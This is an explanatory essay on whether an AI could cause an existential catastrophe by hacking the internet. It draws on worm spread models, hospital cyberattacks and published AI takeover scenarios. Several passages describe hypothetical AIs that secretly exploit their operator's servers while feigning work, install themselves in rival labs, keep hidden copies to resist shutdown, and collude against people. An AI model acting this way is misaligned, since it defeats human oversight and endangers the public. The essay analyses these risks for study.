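# Could an AI cause an existential catastrophe by hacking the internet?

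## What hacking the internet would mean, and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Hacking the internet here means, roughly, breaking into most of the world's networked computers. This would cause an existential catastrophe if, as a result, humanity died out, civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or people permanently lost control over their future. The hypothesis that an AI could do this usually concerns an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, that is very good at writing code. Some people who think about AI risk find this plausible, while others reply that much of what keeps people alive doesn't depend on the internet and that societies recover from failures of power and communications.

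Hacking a computer means making it do something its owner did not permit. It is less obvious what hacking the internet would mean, because the internet isn't a machine and nobody owns it. It consists of many thousands of separate networks that exchange data under shared rules, plus everything attached to them, including phones, office computers, data centres, cash machines and much of the equipment that runs factories and power grids.

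An attacker might break into a very large number of computers connected to the internet and read, copy, delete or lock whatever is on them. The network would keep working, and the attacker would need it to in order to reach more computers. Or an attacker might stop data from moving across the network. The computers at either end would be intact, but card payments, many phone calls and access to records stored in distant data centres would fail. An AI that did this would also cut itself off from the machines it had broken into, so it would be an odd choice for an AI with any further goals. Most ambitiously, an attacker might take over the machines, including ones that operate physical equipment, and keep control of them despite their owners' efforts to get them back.

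Keeping control of a hacked computer is harder than breaking into it, because the owner can usually walk up to it and unplug it. When hackers broke into the University of New Mexico's health system in October 2026, employees got a phone alert telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). Those hackers were a criminal gang, though, and gangs want money rather than permanent control. An AI that wanted to keep control would presumably have copies of itself elsewhere before anyone unplugged the computers.

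### Vulnerabilities, patches and worms

Some break-ins start with a stolen password or a person who opens a malicious link or file. Many others start with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. When a program's maker learns of a vulnerability, its engineers write a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The patch protects only computers that have it installed, and many owners take months to install it or never do.

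A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines such an attack as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability in hardware, firmware (the software built into a device) or ordinary software. Zero-days are valuable partly because they don't last. An attacker who uses one on a single target may keep it secret for years, but using it on a hundred million computers in an afternoon alerts security teams worldwide to the vulnerability.

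Speed therefore matters a lot, and worms can provide it. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Each newly infected machine searches for others to infect, so the attacker's own labour no longer limits how many machines are compromised.

A worm can only get into computers that have a flaw it can use. But an enormous number of the world's computers share the same few operating systems and cloud providers. This exposes them to common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw.

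### Computers that run physical equipment

If an intruder wipes an office computer, the owner loses documents and time. An industrial control system is the set of computers that operate physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves, and an intruder there might be able to cut off a city's water or damage a machine that takes a year to replace. In its 2023 guide to securing such equipment, NIST uses the wider term "operational technology" for all programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, including industrial control, building automation and transport systems.

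Old flaws also tend to last longer in control systems than in laptops. A company can replace its laptops every few years and restart them overnight to install a patch, but a control system may run for decades, and updating it can mean stopping the plant. But each plant has its own arrangement of equipment, so an intruder still has to work out what the equipment does.

Engineers have traditionally protected such systems with an air gap, meaning that the systems have no wired or wireless connection to the internet or any other potentially unsafe network. The *OT Cybersecurity Glossary* of TXOne Networks, a company that sells industrial security products, describes true air gaps as "increasingly rare", because operators want to monitor equipment remotely and link it to their office systems. TXOne has a commercial interest in saying so, but these connections are convenient for operators. Even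 with an air gap, a technician can still bring in an infected laptop.

When the computers fail, operators may have a manual fallback, which means running the equipment or service by hand. For example, a crew can drive to a substation and close a breaker, or a nurse can write a drug order on paper. How well this works depends on details such as whether a valve still has a handle and whether anyone on the night shift has ever turned it.

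Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, cooling and controls run on it. After a total shutdown of the grid, engineers must therefore perform a black start, which means restarting the grid without electricity from outside. NREL's *Black Start*, a page from a US national energy laboratory, gives the example of a diesel generator that starts from a local battery and then provides the steady frequency that other generators need to match.

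According to the US Department of Energy (2019), the self-starting source first powers the plant's control, safety and communication systems, then its cooling and fuel equipment. Operators bring the turbine up to speed and start the remaining generators, and the plant energises its transformer and the nearest transmission lines. Grid operators then arrange a route through the lines, known as a cranking path, to a second plant that can't start itself. The second plant uses this power to start, and the process repeats outward until operators can reconnect the separate working sections of the grid.

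None of this requires the internet in principle. But control and communication systems are among the first to get power back, so after a cyberattack, unlike after a storm, an intruder who still controlled them could interfere with the restart almost from the beginning.

### A hospital without computers

Imagine a hospital called Eastvale General, with 500 beds and no other large hospital nearby. One morning an intruder locks all its computers. The lights stay on and the ventilators keep running, but the nurses can't see which patients are on their ward, what drugs those patients take, or which drugs they are allergic to. The laboratory can't send results, and staff at the outpatient clinic don't know who is coming.

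Eastvale is invented, but almost all of this happened in October 2021 at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff wrote orders by hand, put handwritten labels on blood samples and took them to the laboratory themselves. The laboratory did only critical tests and phoned the results back. Doctors photographed scans with their smartphones. Two midwives checked the identity of each newborn and wrote it on a sticker. Managers postponed elective operations, and ambulances took patients to other hospitals when possible.

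After the attack, the hospital cut back on care that could wait but kept providing most urgent care. Abbou and colleagues compared the weeks after the attack with the same period of 2019. Average weekly operations fell from 243 to 143, and the share of occupied beds fell from 83% to 64%. Births and heart catheterisations (procedures that reach the heart through a blood vessel) showed no statistically significant change.

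It is harder to say how long staff can go on like this. Hackers hit Sky Lakes Medical Center in Oregon in 2020. In *How Sky Lakes Medical Center Overcame a Ransomware Attack* (Wicklund, 2023), its director of information systems said that the prepared procedures worked very well for the first 24 to 48 hours. "And then they all broke down," he said, and staff had to invent new ones. According to the newsletter Report on Patient Privacy (2022), the University of Vermont's hospital had drilled for an outage of 12 hours at most, and one of the first jobs after the real attack was teaching some of the doctors to work on paper.

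The hospitals that broke down didn't close, however. Johnson Memorial, another hospital attacked in October 2021, kept its records with pen and paper for a month, KFF Health News reported in *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. At Hillel Yaffe the laboratory system came back after about a week, the imaging archive in the second week, patient records in the fourth and email in the eighth. The New Mexico system's facilities were fully functional only two days after the attack, Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*. The Joint Commission, in *Preserving patient safety after a cyberattack* (2023), advises the US hospitals it accredits to prepare for "four weeks or longer" without life-critical technology. So Eastvale looks able to survive a month or two on paper as an institution.

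Some patients don't survive it. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies and found that the patients most at risk included those who need urgent treatment, such as people with strokes or major injuries. Others, including people with cancer or diabetes, depend on digital equipment for treatment and can decline quickly without it. Straw and colleagues cite an estimate that deaths among hospital patients rise by 34–38% while an attack has the systems down. The same line of research estimates that ransomware attacks on US hospitals (in which criminals lock computers and demand payment) killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Medicare mainly covers older Americans, so the full toll is probably higher, but it is far below a scale that would threaten civilisation.

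These cases are an imperfect guide to a worldwide attack. Hillel Yaffe got through its first weeks with a lot of outside help. Other hospitals took its patients, national cyber experts helped build it a new network, and staff used laptops on the mobile phone network to read patients' histories from a national records system. If the same intruder had taken down every hospital in the country, along with the phone network, most of that help would have been unavailable. The Joint Commission warns hospitals to plan for disruption "across a broad geographic area" if an attack compromises internet infrastructure. If the grid failed too, Eastvale would be running on its diesel generators, probably with enough fuel for days rather than weeks unless somebody could deliver more.

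### Disruption, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The attack on Hillel Yaffe hospital was a disruption. People suffered and some services stopped, but the society around the hospital carried on. An attack on a thousand hospitals would be far worse, but it would probably still be a disruption rather than an existential catastrophe.

A global catastrophe is a very large worldwide loss of life or function from which humanity could still recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the threshold for what they call catastrophic risk at about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. They count everyone affected, not only the dead, and their historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic. They also classify AI-written malware that cripples a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure as a catastrophic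 risk rather than an existential one.

An existential catastrophe takes one of three forms: humanity goes extinct; civilisation collapses and never recovers, though some people survive; or humanity permanently loses control over its future, perhaps to an AI, while most people are still alive. Grey and Segerie use a slightly broader definition, which includes any outcome that permanently stops civilisation from achieving as much as it otherwise could.

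An existential catastrophe differs from a global one in being permanent, whatever the death toll. A permanent takeover would be existential even if it killed nobody. If a disaster killed nine in ten people but the survivors' descendants rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about civilisational resilience, the ability of societies to keep people alive through a large failure and rebuild afterwards.

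### From hacked computers to the end of civilisation

In its most direct form, the claim that hacking could end civilisation depends on four links:

1. **Spread.** An AI can compromise computer systems very widely.
2. **Physical harm.** The compromise does lasting damage in the physical world, for instance to power, water or food supplies.
3. **Mass death.** That damage kills people on a vast scale.
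4. **No recovery.** The survivors, if there are any, cannot rebuild.

Each step in this chain can happen without leading to the next. An AI could read half the world's email without damaging any physical equipment. It could wreck equipment that crews then work around by hand, or cause a terrible famine after which people rebuild over a century or two. Grey and Segerie cite a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez for the view that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

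Because every link has to hold, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all four) = P(spread) × P(physical harm, given spread) × P(mass death, given physical harm) × P(no recovery, given mass death)

Each probability assumes that the earlier links in the chain have already happened. If all four were 90%, their product would be about 66%. If three were 90% and the other were 1%, it would be about 0.7%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why one well-supported low estimate can matter more than three high ones. One can't simply use the damage rate from ordinary cyberattacks, because an AI skilled enough to break in everywhere might also be unusually good at causing physical damage and obstructing repairs.

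An existential catastrophe could also happen without most of this chain. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, might seek power rather than destruction. It could use hacked computers to steal money, run more copies of itself, read governments' plans or get access to weapons. It would have good reason to keep the grid up, since it runs on electricity too. Grey and Segerie list permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI as an existential risk alongside extinction. The hack would still have to spread, at least to the systems that matter, but it would not have to cause a blackout or famine, or leave survivors unable to rebuild.

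The alternative also has difficult steps. The AI has to keep hold of machines whose owners can unplug them, turn control of computers into control of people and territory, and then never lose it. Still, its probability adds to that of the four-link chain (apart from any overlap). Proof that hospitals can work on paper and that engineers can restart a dead grid is good evidence against the four-link chain, but much weaker evidence against the alternative, in which an AI leaves Eastvale's computers running and quietly reads everything on them.

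## Arguments for and against, from general reasoning

Most writers who think an AI could defeat humanity expect it to hack computers along the way, but few claim that hacking alone would be enough. In their scenarios, the AI uses hacking to get money, computing power or secrecy, and then uses other means to conquer or kill people.

The stronger claim appears in the comments under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a LessWrong forum post. A commenter living in China, where almost everything depends on internet access, thought that losing it for a few weeks would do significant harm and that losing it forever would reduce people to foraging. Another imagined AI systems sabotaging food production and logistics until most people starved, froze or couldn't get their medicine. In this scenario, the survivors would pose little threat to the machines.

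This version needs all four links, from spread to no recovery. The last is harder to bring about than it looks, because either the survivors must be unable to rebuild even if nobody interferes, or the AI must still be running and stop them. To keep running, the AI would need another source of electricity after bringing down the world's power supply.

### Hacking as a step towards something else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond any human's. Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. They are hacking into software across the world, designing better AI, manipulating people, getting rich quickly, planning better than humans can, and developing weapons that could overpower human militaries. The weapons are what would win a war.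 Hacking would help the AI get them, but an AI with the other five powers could probably get them without hacking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, gives hacking an even smaller role. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of an online chat, he treats nanosystems, molecular-scale machinery that an AI would engineer, as the decisive technology. He considers the case that nanosystems are possible even stronger than the case for superintelligence, because one can calculate lower bounds on what they could do. He mentions hacking mostly as a way for people to steal AGI. He expects intelligence services to take the code from companies and from each other until someone reckless runs it. In his 2022 scenario, which José Luis Ricón quotes in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, the AI goes online and, without having to hack anything,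 orders proteins by email and bribes or persuades someone to mix them.

If an early AGI could build nanosystems like these, it would hardly matter how fast engineers can restart a power grid. Otherwise, the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would need another way to defeat humanity, and hacking is one candidate.

Karnofsky's own argument needs neither superintelligence nor nanosystems. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates how many copies of it could run. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could reuse the same hardware:

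copies running for a year = computing power used in training ÷ computing power one copy uses in a year

Based on estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, this comes to several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to take down civilisation using only the internet.

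Hacking comes up at two points in Karnofsky's story. Early on, the AIs might find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and pretend to work on its projects while using its computers for their own. Much later, they might defeat humanity by infiltrating computers worldwide so thoroughly that they can disable or control most other people's equipment. But Karnofsky lists this alongside building overwhelming military force and developing bioweapons, and by then the AIs also have money, property and probably human allies.

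The argument that an AI could run a very large number of copies is convincing for finding vulnerabilities, because a hundred million copies can each read a different piece of software. It's less convincing for anything that takes time in the physical world. For example, a factory would not produce robots a million times faster even if a million times more engineers were thinking about it.

Karnofsky also explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate with each other against people, and he leaves the question of why they would for later essays. If only one copy goes rogue, it starts without the advantage of numbers and must first find hardware to run more copies.

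### A takeover without exotic technology

Ricón asked how much of the danger remains without anything that sounds like science fiction. He assumed that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can't improve itself much, and that it can't persuade people better than the best human con artist. The AI keeps three advantages over people: speed, memory and planning. He compares it to a company like Google whose employees can read each other's thoughts, remember as much as they like, and think 100 times faster than normal. He also gave it the worst possible goal, making Earth uninhabitable.

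He concluded that this would still be an existential risk if people gave it enough time. He thought an AGI would obviously try hacking, and found it very plausible that it could get resources by taking over computers or holding them to ransom. But he wasn't sure how much worse an AGI would make things, since criminals and governments already attack systems constantly.

Ricón expects AIs to find kinds of break-in that nobody had thought of, because software follows strict rules and an AI can test an attack on a copy of a program any number of times. He doesn't expect the same in politics or society, where an AI can't run the experiment first. For example, he is "very skeptical" of another writer's scenario in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy. If he's right, an AI could be vastly superhuman at breaking into computer systems but only somewhat superhuman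 at using those break-ins to make a country collapse.

He also doubted that an AGI could run on just any computer on the internet. When he wrote, running GPT-3 took about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, and he expected an AGI to be much larger. It could use hacked phones and laptops to run small programs, but the AI itself would have to stay in large data centres. He argued that if a handful of cloud companies could keep it out, most of the computing power that matters would be safe, even if 99.99% of personal computers weren't.

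Several reviewers of the essay disagreed. Carl Shulman said that spreading an AI over many machines is more feasible than Ricón thought, and that an AI might seize part of a data centre without the owners noticing. Another reviewer sent him a simulation in which training large models over the internet was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower than usual, even with the hardware in eight cities on three continents. Others pointed out that engineers keep making models smaller. Ricón accepted much of this, and admitted that he could be wrong if capable models shrink enough to run on ordinary machines. General reasoning therefore can't settle how many places an AI could hide, because the answer depends partly on hardware.

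His scenarios for what comes next mostly involve the AI getting some kind of body. In one, the AI uses a stolen identity to register a company, hires someone to attend meetings in person, and poses as a reclusive founder who wants to build robots. He comes to think that without nanotechnology, an AGI needs either cooperative humans or a decent number of general-purpose robots, and he isn't sure anyone can engineer good robots without trial and error and experts on site.

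*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a similar scenario that also starts with hacking. An AI inside one company secretly breaks into rival labs and installs itself in their best systems, so people believe they have several competing AIs when they have only one. It gives them all technical advances, and over a few years they automate their economies and armies. By then the AI controls what people see on their screens and can kill them in many ways. The paper says the hard part is "automating the economy, not actually killing us", because if the AI killed people first, nobody would be left to do the manual work. A commenter replied that the AI could skip food, films and medicine, and concentrate on automating computers, transport, mining and weapons. That would reduce the work, but those industries are still a large part of the economy and depend on millions of people.

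### The case for resilience

One reply to all these scenarios is that an AI would at first depend on people. A commenter on the Yudkowsky discussion pointed out that until AGIs are self-sufficient, they rely on humans for electricity and hardware, and humans can physically attack them, so they would have to "play nice for a while". This is a good reason to doubt that a rogue AI would begin by wrecking the grid. It is less reassuring if the AI is patient, and the same commenter expected things to drift out of human control sooner or later anyway.

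It also doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care about surviving, such as the one Ricón imagined or a weapon a government built for retaliation. That AI could crash everything, including itself. But it would get only one attempt, and it wouldn't be around to interfere with the repairs.

Another argument for resilience is that an attacker can't reach equipment that people run by hand. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, recommend local human-operated controls, paper backups of critical records and manual signalling. They add that existing infrastructure often lacks such fallbacks, largely because they cost money or operators trust their defences to keep intruders out. Manual operation therefore protects some places much better than others.

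The variety of industrial plants also protects people, since an attacker has to study each one separately. Karnofsky's hundred million AI copies would greatly weaken this protection, since each could study a different plant. They wouldn't remove it, because plans and manuals are often out of date, and an attacker that misjudges the equipment may only trip a safety switch and reveal itself.

Karnofsky accepts much of this. He thinks civilisation is "pretty robust", because it went through two world wars and enormous social changes without seeming to come very close to collapse. But he worries about an opponent with human abilities and superior numbers, which civilisation has never faced.

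But people would have AIs of their own. Critics of Yudkowsky's view expect many AGIs with different goals to exist at once, so that some could watch the others. One commenter argued that even Russia, which has thousands of geniuses and plenty of weapons, probably couldn't take over the world if it tried. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help people if the AIs prefer to side with each other. Whether they would do so depends on how people train them, not on how computer networks work.

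Another commenter replied by citing the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors won even while fighting each other, mainly because they got about 100 times their own number of local warriors to fight for them. Similarly, in a cold war, the American and Chinese AIs would each persuade their own side that the other's AI is worse. The critic answered that the Spanish had been isolated from the Aztecs and far ahead in technology, while today it's hard to get far ahead in secret. However, Britain and India had more than a century of shared history and trade before Britain took over India.

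These analogies show that a small force can win by recruiting local allies. They are weaker evidence about hacking, because the Spanish and the British came in person, with soldiers. An AI on the internet would have to do all its recruiting through messages and money. However, it could learn a great deal about the people it was recruiting, partly by hacking banks and inboxes.

Ricón thinks this makes resilience more worthwhile than many people in AI safety assume. He is at least as optimistic about improving cybersecurity, biosecurity and coordination between the owners of large computers as he is about building AIs that reliably do no harm. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the essay, found that really unlikely. He compared Ricón's approach to reducing the risks of self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers instead of making the cars safer. Ricón conceded that fixing one system is normally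 cheaper than adapting the world to it, but he still wanted more resilience because some people will build dangerous AIs on purpose. He also argued that if a rogue AI could easily take over the world, so could the owners of an obedient one.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Much depends on whether AI makes computers easier to break into or easier to protect. The economist Robin Hanson expects attackers to gain first. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe* (2026), he argues that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but companies were in too much of a hurry to do it. As a result, most software is full of security holes. The long time people need to find and exploit these holes has protected it, and AI removes that protection. AI can also help with repairs, but security experts told Hanson that holes in insecure systems are much easier to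 find and exploit than to patch.

He therefore expects attackers to be able to hack most software cheaply for perhaps a few years. Companies would respond by offering fewer programs with fewer features until they had rewritten their software securely. He doesn't predict mass death. He says "I don't think we know" how vulnerable electricity, cars, traffic lights, voting and payments are.

Readers of Overcoming Bias argued with Hanson from both sides. One said that AI also helps defenders, who can use it to monitor enormous amounts of traffic and block attacks before they do serious damage. This reader added that good security has several layers, and an attacker has to get through all of them. Another replied that there are so many holes that patching some is like leaving an attacker 80 ways in instead of 100. A third thought Hanson was too optimistic about careful programming, because Claude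 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had found holes even in operating systems whose developers put security first. If software did become unreliable, this reader expected it to stay that way for at least five years. One reader's firm was already planning for all its internet-connected PCs to be down for months, and had set some machines aside offline.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts a flood of attacks in the short term, because so many systems will stay unpatched. He expects that AIs will eventually find and fix vulnerabilities as a normal part of writing software, which will make it much more secure.

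Defenders can also remove flaws before anyone finds them. According to AI Engineer (2026), Jack Cable, who worked on a US government paper about secure software design, thinks that nearly all the vulnerabilities found by leading models belong to familiar classes. A design that rules out a whole class prevents even the flaws in it that nobody has discovered yet. This suggests that defenders can do better than patching flaws one at a time. But such designs work best in new or rewritten software, so they do little for old equipment, such as a pump controller that has been running since 1998.

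Hanson and Schneier broadly agree that the near future is more dangerous than the distant one. An early AGI might arrive during that dangerous period, so the first link in the argument, that it could break into systems very widely, is fairly plausible. Neither of them argues that this would end civilisation. That next step is uncertain because people who expect software to fail start preparing for it, as the reader with the offline PCs did.

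### Catastrophe short of extinction

Dubber and Lazar criticise AI safety researchers for being vague about how a rogue AI would do large-scale damage, and they offer a more specific route that doesn't need superintelligence. They are concerned about "military AI cyber agents", fully autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed one. They regard reliable autonomous decision-making as the weakest part of the technology, but a much lower hurdle than superintelligence.

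Governments would design AI agents for cyberwar to attack electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these is a good way to coerce an enemy. Smaller countries might want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if their leaders are dead or cut off. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy the agents before testing them properly, and one might eventually escape their control. Unlike a rogue military drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, a rogue program could keep going indefinitely. It could copy itself across the world's networks, hide, and restore itself from the remaining copies whenever defenders removed some. Removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the telecommunications system.

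Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that such an agent would be too fragile. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that together did more than $14 billion of damage even though they couldn't adapt. They also argue that an AI could move around unnoticed despite its size, because thieves have repeatedly copied hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations before anyone reacted. They don't expect a treaty to help much, because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. They concede that an AI spread over many distant machines would be slow, but expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

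The paper's argument about persistence is stronger than its argument about deaths. It defines a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that causes enormous losses, and puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. An attack could meet that definition without being close to a global catastrophe, let alone an existential one. The paper doesn't estimate how many people would die without power or water, or how long an agent could keep either shut off.

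Such an agent also depends on a working network. It could strike, wait for people to restore service, and strike again. After a few rounds, though, operators would presumably disconnect their pumps and breakers from the network and pay people to run them by hand. The world would be poorer and more dangerous, but people could still live in it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about competition between states, gives a different reason to think that even a huge cyberattack might not be decisive. It distinguishes weapons that would give a country great advantages from those that would give it a complete monopoly on power. It puts an AI cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively" destroy a state's critical infrastructure in the first group, which it calls "subnuclear", because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To gain a monopoly,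 a country would need something like the ability to find every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile.

This carries over only partly to a rogue AI, which has data centres to threaten but no cities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could sabotage a dangerous AI project fairly easily, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical strikes on its data centres. So people can use hacking and force against an AI too, at least while they know where it is. But a "subnuclear" attack could still lead to nuclear war, because a government that has just lost its power grid and doesn't know who did it might launch its missiles.

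### Lasting harm and lasting control

If the most confident people are right and an AI could hack anything, the first link, spread, is certain, but an existential catastrophe through destruction still depends on the other three. Someone who previously thought spread was 50% likely should double their estimate of the total probability, if nothing else changes. But if they think there's a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity fails to recover from mass death, their total still can't exceed 1 in 1,000. To exceed that limit, the AI would also need abilities that raise the other probabilities, and Ricón's point about software and society is a reason not to assume that those abilities grow at the same rate as its hacking skill.

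To obstruct the rebuilding, the AI would also have to survive the collapse it caused. It would need generators, fuel, spare parts, and someone or something to install them. An AI that wanted to take over and leave everything running would need much the same things, which is why the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario acquire a headquarters and the AI in Ricón's goes into robotics. An AI can use hacking to pay for these things and hide them, but not to do the physical work. Without robots, it would need people to work for it, whether for money, out of fear, or without knowing who their employer is.

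This requirement gets easier to meet as people automate more. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argued that an AI can never kill everyone if humans keep control of the robot factories, armed drones and virus laboratories it would need. But companies and armies have good reasons to hand over control of such equipment long before any attack. An AI that broke into the world's computers today would find relatively few robots to command, whereas the same break-in could give it nearly everything it needed in an economy where machines did most of the mining, driving and fighting.

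Not everything is computerised, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI could starve the world by switching off its computers. It is a poor objection if the AI wants control and leaves them on. Resilience still matters in that case, because people can unplug a hacked computer only if they can manage without it. If a country would starve after a week offline, an AI in its networks can safely ignore threats to shut them down, and can make threats of its own. If the country can get through two months on manual fallbacks, its government can turn the machines off and clean them. Eastvale's managers could do the same with a hospital's computers, but first they would have to suspect that they had been hacked.

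## Models of how far and how fast a break-in could spread

How much warning people would get of a worldwide break-in depends partly on how fast it spread. Computer scientists model worms with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population of fixed size. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted it to Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001:

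da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, t is time, and K is the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still clean. The worm spreads faster as a grows, because more machines are scanning for others to infect, then slows as 1 − a shrinks, because most of the machines they find are already infected.

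Suppose a million machines are vulnerable, one of them is infected, and K is 2 per hour. The number of infected machines then doubles about every 21 minutes at first (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by K).

| Hours since release | Infected machines | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | about 400 | 0.04% |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 2% |
| 6 | about 140,000 | 14% |
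| 7 | about 546,000 | 55% |
| 8 | about 899,000 | 90% |
| 9 | about 985,000 | 98.5% |

Hardly anyone would notice the worm for the first five hours, but three hours later it would have infected 90% of the vulnerable machines. The number of vulnerable machines makes surprisingly little difference to the timing. With 100 million of them and the same K, the worm would take only 2.3 hours longer to infect half. But if K doubled, every stage would take half as long.

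This very simple model assumes that infected machines choose targets at random and are all equally fast, and that nobody patches or cleans any machines. It still fitted Code Red reasonably well, with a K of about 1.8 per hour. The worm had found most of the servers it could infect by the time it switched itself off at midnight, as programmed.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the worm's growth from traffic that reached monitored parts of the internet. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It infected at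 least 75,000 machines.

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that K was about 4.9 per minute, or roughly 160 times Code Red's. If Slammer started from a single machine, the equation predicts that it would infect half of the 75,000 machines in about 2 minutes 20 seconds and 90% in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The early data fit the curve extremely well. After about three minutes, growth slowed and fell behind the equation's prediction, because the infected machines were sending so much traffic that they clogged the networks the worm needed.

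This error doesn't help defenders much, since they can't organise a response in ten minutes either. Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost everything it could. They were fortunate that its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could do more harm than the worm.

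Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but it overloaded networks and database servers, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. A quieter version, which a patient AI would presumably prefer, might have been worse. If Slammer had stopped searching for new machines after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and it could have stayed on many of the infected machines for later use.

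### Faster worms, and what they might cost

Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms like Slammer the year before. In one of their simulations, a worm infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They also calculated that a well-prepared attacker could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in less than 30 seconds, so fast that "no human-mediated counter-response is possible".

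Slammer made the 15-minute figure look realistic. The 30-second figure is more doubtful, because it assumes that copies of the worm don't slow each other down, whereas Slammer's did. Staniford and colleagues admitted that this effect was hard to analyse. Both figures also describe the internet of 2002. Connections are far faster now, but many more computers install patches automatically or sit behind equipment that blocks unexpected traffic.

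Their third scenario is closer to what a cautious AI might do. They estimated that a slow worm that blended into normal traffic could take over more than 10 million machines without anyone noticing an outbreak. For comparison, the internet then had about 12.6 million web servers. A slow worm has to avoid detection for weeks, while a fast one is limited mainly by network capacity.

If a worm spreads in minutes, only automatic defences can stop it. In a bibliography of worm research from SRI, a research institute in California, one team reports that such defences can work even against the fastest worm designs. But even if a defence works in a research project, it protects only the networks whose owners install it.

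Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson later estimated that the worst plausible worm would cause $50 billion in damage, equal to about 0.4% of the American economy's annual output at the time. They imagined a worm that attacked services common to most Windows computers in the United States, and wanted to know how much society should spend on defence. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) calls their calculation crude. A similar worm would presumably cost much more today, since businesses do so much more on computers.

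But this is an estimate of economic damage, which can't be converted into deaths. The spread equation can't be used to estimate deaths either, because it counts an infected cash register and an infected pump controller as one machine each, even though only the second could cut off a city's water. Fast worms are therefore good evidence that an AI could compromise computers very widely, but almost no evidence that this would do lasting physical harm.

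### How many machines a worm can reach

In the equation, a worm always eventually infects every vulnerable machine, meaning every machine that has the flaw and that the worm can reach. These machines may be a small share of the world's computers.

Imagine a world with a billion computers, where 40% run a program with a certain flaw. Half of all computers are on networks that a worm can reach from the internet, and owners have patched 40% of the copies of the program. If these proportions are unrelated to each other, the worm can infect

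1 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 120 million computers,

or 12% of the total. If the flaw is a zero-day, nobody has a patch, and the figure rises to 200 million.

Patching also slows a worm down, because its searches succeed less often. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August 2001, its K had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. The worm's code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the intervening 11 days. Varied software has a similar effect, since each flaw is in fewer machines, but it gives little protection against a worm as fast as Slammer. Moore and colleagues estimated that even if only 20,000 machines were vulnerable, such a worm could infect them in under an hour.

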